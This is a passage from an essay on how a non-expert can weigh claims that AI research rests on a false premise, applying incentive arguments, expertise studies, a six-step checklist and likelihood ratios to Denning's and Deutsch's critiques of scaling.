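In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about "civilizational dysfunction and outperformance" (MIRI, 2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a mistake is unlikely to last where many capable people would profit from correcting it. If a company's shares are obviously too cheap, investors buy them until they aren't. Startups are different because outsiders can't bet against them, so the most optimistic investors set the price. When a photo-sharing startup called Color Labs raised $41 million, many onlookers predicted that it would fail. They were right, but they had no way to profit from their prediction, so it didn't affect the price.

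A useful research project may go undone for years if it would bring scientists few citations and funders little prestige, even if everyone involved means well. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that a blogger might well be right that a central bank's policy is foolish, because insiders who agree may find it hard to act, but a blogger who says that IBM's shares are mispriced is probably wrong.

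A novice should ask who would gain by showing that a premise of AI research is false. If scaling is the wrong route, a company with a better one could make a fortune, and investors can already bet against chipmakers such as Nvidia. A mistake about scaling is therefore unlikely to last for decades, though the prices of private AI companies may stay too high for a while, as Color Labs' did. There is less to gain from disproving the behavioural premise, because a researcher who shows that a benchmark doesn't measure intelligence may publish a paper but won't get a record score or a customer. A physicist who disproved the computational premise would become famous, but no company is paying anyone to try.

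This kind of reasoning is easily misused to dismiss any field, because every field has funders, fashions and careers to protect. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*. He imagines someone who decides that physicists can't know much about the Higgs boson because academia is broken, and warns that a sloppy thinker will "detect inadequacy every time". Even a careful thinker can make mistakes, and Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, reported one that he thinks undermines one of the book's key points.

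An outsider can apply the same reasoning to a field she has good reason to trust. If it would discredit astronomy as well as AI, it doesn't distinguish sound fields from unsound ones. She can also apply it to the critics. A reader of Aaronson's review, for example, complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own.

In *Trusting Experts*, a discussion with Habryka, Gregory Lewis says that his own opinion should count for no more than that of anyone else who is equally well informed, and that people should usually defer more to established expertise. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't help much with scaling, where the established experts disagree. Yudkowsky says that choosing the right side in such a dispute takes far less work than contributing to the field, just as picking the likely winner of a fifty-kilometre race takes less work than winning it. But he concedes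 that many people who try to choose end up trusting faith healers.

### Understanding the arguments

Yudkowsky has also argued that a good enough argument "screens off" the authority of the person who gives it. In his example, a lawn sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night shouldn't change her estimate, because night matters only through its effect on the sprinkler. Similarly, experts' opinions are evidence because good arguments tend to persuade experts, so someone who fully understands the arguments has little more to learn from knowing who accepts them.

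He concedes that authority is never entirely irrelevant. A leading expert is more likely to know of unmentioned contrary evidence, and some steps in an argument take years of experience to judge. So the principle works best for short, self-contained arguments. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, for example, requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent. A reader who has seen this gap has little reason to overlook it just because Penrose, an eminent physicist, defends the argument. But the case for scaling depends on thousands of experiments, so she still needs experts to help her judge it.

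An outsider might try to learn from the experts by talking to them. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) uses the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in a specialist group's talk without the ability to do its work. Harry Collins, a sociologist, has spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* reports that when he answered written questions about the subject, physicists had a hard time telling his answers from a real physicist's, though the test excluded mathematics. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, and in a similar test, questioners with normal sight couldn't pick them out by their answers. Collins and Evans conjecture that talk alone can, in principle, make someone as fluent as a practitioner, but say that this may be wrong.

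Someone can be fluent in a field and still be wrong. In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors with arms four kilometres long. Using the arguments of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, Collins claimed that the builders hadn't learned enough about noise from their 40-metre prototype. Barish said they had, and he seems to have been right, since the detectors reached their planned sensitivity in 2005. Collins says the aim is to identify the people who can make a sensible contribution, not the ones who are correct.

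Becoming fluent in the field's language takes years, and someone who learned it in an AI laboratory would probably pick up the laboratory's assumptions along with its vocabulary. A novice with less time would do better to talk to people on both sides and ask each for the best argument against their own view.

### A procedure in six steps

These methods are more useful in a fixed order, starting with what costs least:

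1. **Name the premise.** Nobody can test the claim that AI "rests on a mistake" until the critic says what the mistake is.
2. **List the conclusions that need it.** Much of what a field believes may survive the loss of one premise.
3. **Ask what the critic predicts that the field doesn't.** Aaronson adds that a theory's supporters shouldn't have the final say over what it predicts, or they can explain away any result. He borrows a word from David Deutsch and says that a theory should be "rigid", so that anyone can see what it predicts.
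4. **Ask whether the critic can explain the field's successes.** If the premise is false, something else must account for them.
5. **Check whether the critics agree on the error.** Ten critics who name ten different errors give little support to any one of them.
6. **Look for outside tests.** The best judges are people or events that don't depend on the premise.

The steps don't involve guessing at anyone's motives, which makes it harder to dismiss a sound field. Duesberg, for example, named a clear premise but failed the third and fourth steps, because his predictions were wrong and he couldn't explain why antiviral drugs worked.

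### Denning's claim

Denning rejects the computational premise because he thinks nobody can encode tacit knowledge. He also rejects the imitation game as a test of intelligence, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

A person outside the field can check which conclusions depend on the disputed premise. If Denning is right, no computer will have intelligence like ours, but computers could still prove theorems, write software and put people out of work. They could even reach AGI as most surveys define it, if they could do the tasks with some other kind of knowledge.

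Results from five-minute conversations count against his prediction that LLMs won't produce thought indistinguishable from a person's. His argument could yield a better prediction, that if nobody can encode performance skills, robots will stop improving well before they can do a nurse's job. Most AI researchers would presumably expect slow but continuing progress. Robots' slow progress so far fits both views.

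The claim should account for the field's successes as well as its failures. Denning explains well why Cyc's millions of hand-written entries didn't produce common sense. He has more trouble explaining how machines recognize faces, unless he grants that they have tacit knowledge of their own.

*Agreement among critics.* Even critics close to Denning disagree about what computers lack. Dreyfus also emphasized the body. Collins agrees that computers can't be intelligent, but he thinks the reason is that they can't become members of a society. They disagreed over Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet Sacks described her as completely fluent in speech. Douglas Lenat, who founded Cyc, used her case against Dreyfus. Collins sided with Lenat on this point, arguing in 1996 that a person can learn a community's concepts from its talk,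 as long as most other members have ordinary bodies. Dreyfus's side answered that even Madeleine had a body with a front and a back. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks isn't a reliable source on the question, because he was writing for a different purpose.

In the colour-blind experiments, people without an experience could talk about it as well as people with it. That is evidence against the idea that such talk requires the experience, though everyone tested had a human brain and upbringing. Hospitals and restaurants will be better judges of practical skills than philosophers or AI researchers.

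Denning's claim gives some reason to doubt that machines will master physical and social skills soon. But it gives an outsider little reason to think AGI is impossible, mainly because few conclusions about what machines can *do* depend on his premise.

### Deutsch's claim

Deutsch accepts that a computer could think, but he rejects the scaling premise because he thinks nobody can build an AGI without first understanding how minds create new explanations.

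Forecasts that current methods will produce AGI within a few years depend on the scaling premise. He accepts that LLMs are useful and that AGI is possible, and neither of these depends on that premise.

A person outside the field can also check what the claim predicts. Deutsch has said what would change his mind: a model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem. Naming a test is much better than refusing to, but this one is so demanding that he could be wrong for a long time before anyone could show it. His theory's predictions about lesser achievements are less clear. A reader of his 2012 essay might have expected a program without human creativity to be of little use in proving the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude made important advances in the proof that Alpöge released in November 2026. Deutsch could answer that people chose the problem and steered the work.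 But if his theory would have fitted either Claude's success or its failure, it wasn't rigid in his own sense.

An outsider can test the claim against AI's successes. Fluent chatbots are easy to explain as recombining what people have written, but new mathematical ideas are harder to explain that way. Deutsch can say that the system searched for answers to a question someone else had posed. That is a reasonable account of a proof, but it also describes what many human mathematicians do.

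LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Marcus share Deutsch's doubt about LLMs but not his explanation for it, so an outsider can give some weight to the doubt and much less to the explanation.

Researchers could use Hassabis's relativity test, but another test would be easier to run. They could ask a model to propose mathematics problems, mix them with problems proposed by doctoral students, and have mathematicians judge which are worth working on without knowing where they came from. If the model's problems were consistently as good as the students', Deutsch would have to explain what ability the model still lacked. He could object that it chose problems only because someone told it to, so it would be best to ask him before running the test whether he would make that objection.

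Deutsch's claim fares better than Denning's. It bears directly on a premise that people are spending fortunes on, and some evidence would count against it. But he hasn't shown that LLMs can't acquire the ability he cares about.

### Putting numbers on it

A novice can combine her findings using likelihood ratios, as Goldman did for a second expert's opinion. Here each ratio is the probability of a finding if the premise is false, divided by its probability if the premise is true.

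The probabilities below are invented, but the three pieces of evidence are real. The evidence concerns the scaling premise, which here includes reinforcement learning and tools.

| Evidence | Chance if the premise is false | Chance if it is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent researchers with very different ideas doubt that LLMs are enough | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before the end of 2026 | 5% | 20% | 1/4 |
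| Continual learning is still an unsolved problem | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 2 × 1/4 × 1.5, or 0.75. If she first thought there was a 30% chance that the premise is false, her odds were 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 0.75 gives about 0.32, which is a probability of about 24%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. She shouldn't include separate ratios of 1/4 for the olympiad medals and the FrontierMath score, because the same advance in reasoning produced all of these results. Counting that advance three times would give 1/64 instead of 1/4.

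Suppose she also decides in advance to test the premise by whether an LLM-based system that keeps learning from its own work appears by the end of 2029. She gives this a 50% chance if the premise is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the system appears, she multiplies her odds that the premise is false by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. If it doesn't, she multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8.

| Starting chance that the premise is false | After the three pieces of evidence | If the system appears | If it doesn't |
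|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 13% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 37% |
| 50% | 43% | 13% | 57% |
| 80% | 75% | 38% | 84% |

With these numbers, the present evidence barely changes anyone's estimate, so someone who started at 10% and someone who started at 80% would still disagree almost as much as before. A successful test would narrow the gap far more, provided they had agreed beforehand on what results to expect under each view.

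The starting figure needs as much care as the ratios. If a novice starts at 80% because most respondents to AAAI's survey doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, she has already counted expert doubt and shouldn't count it again as evidence. Without the ratio of 2 for the eminent doubters, the evidence would lower her estimate to 60%, not 75%.
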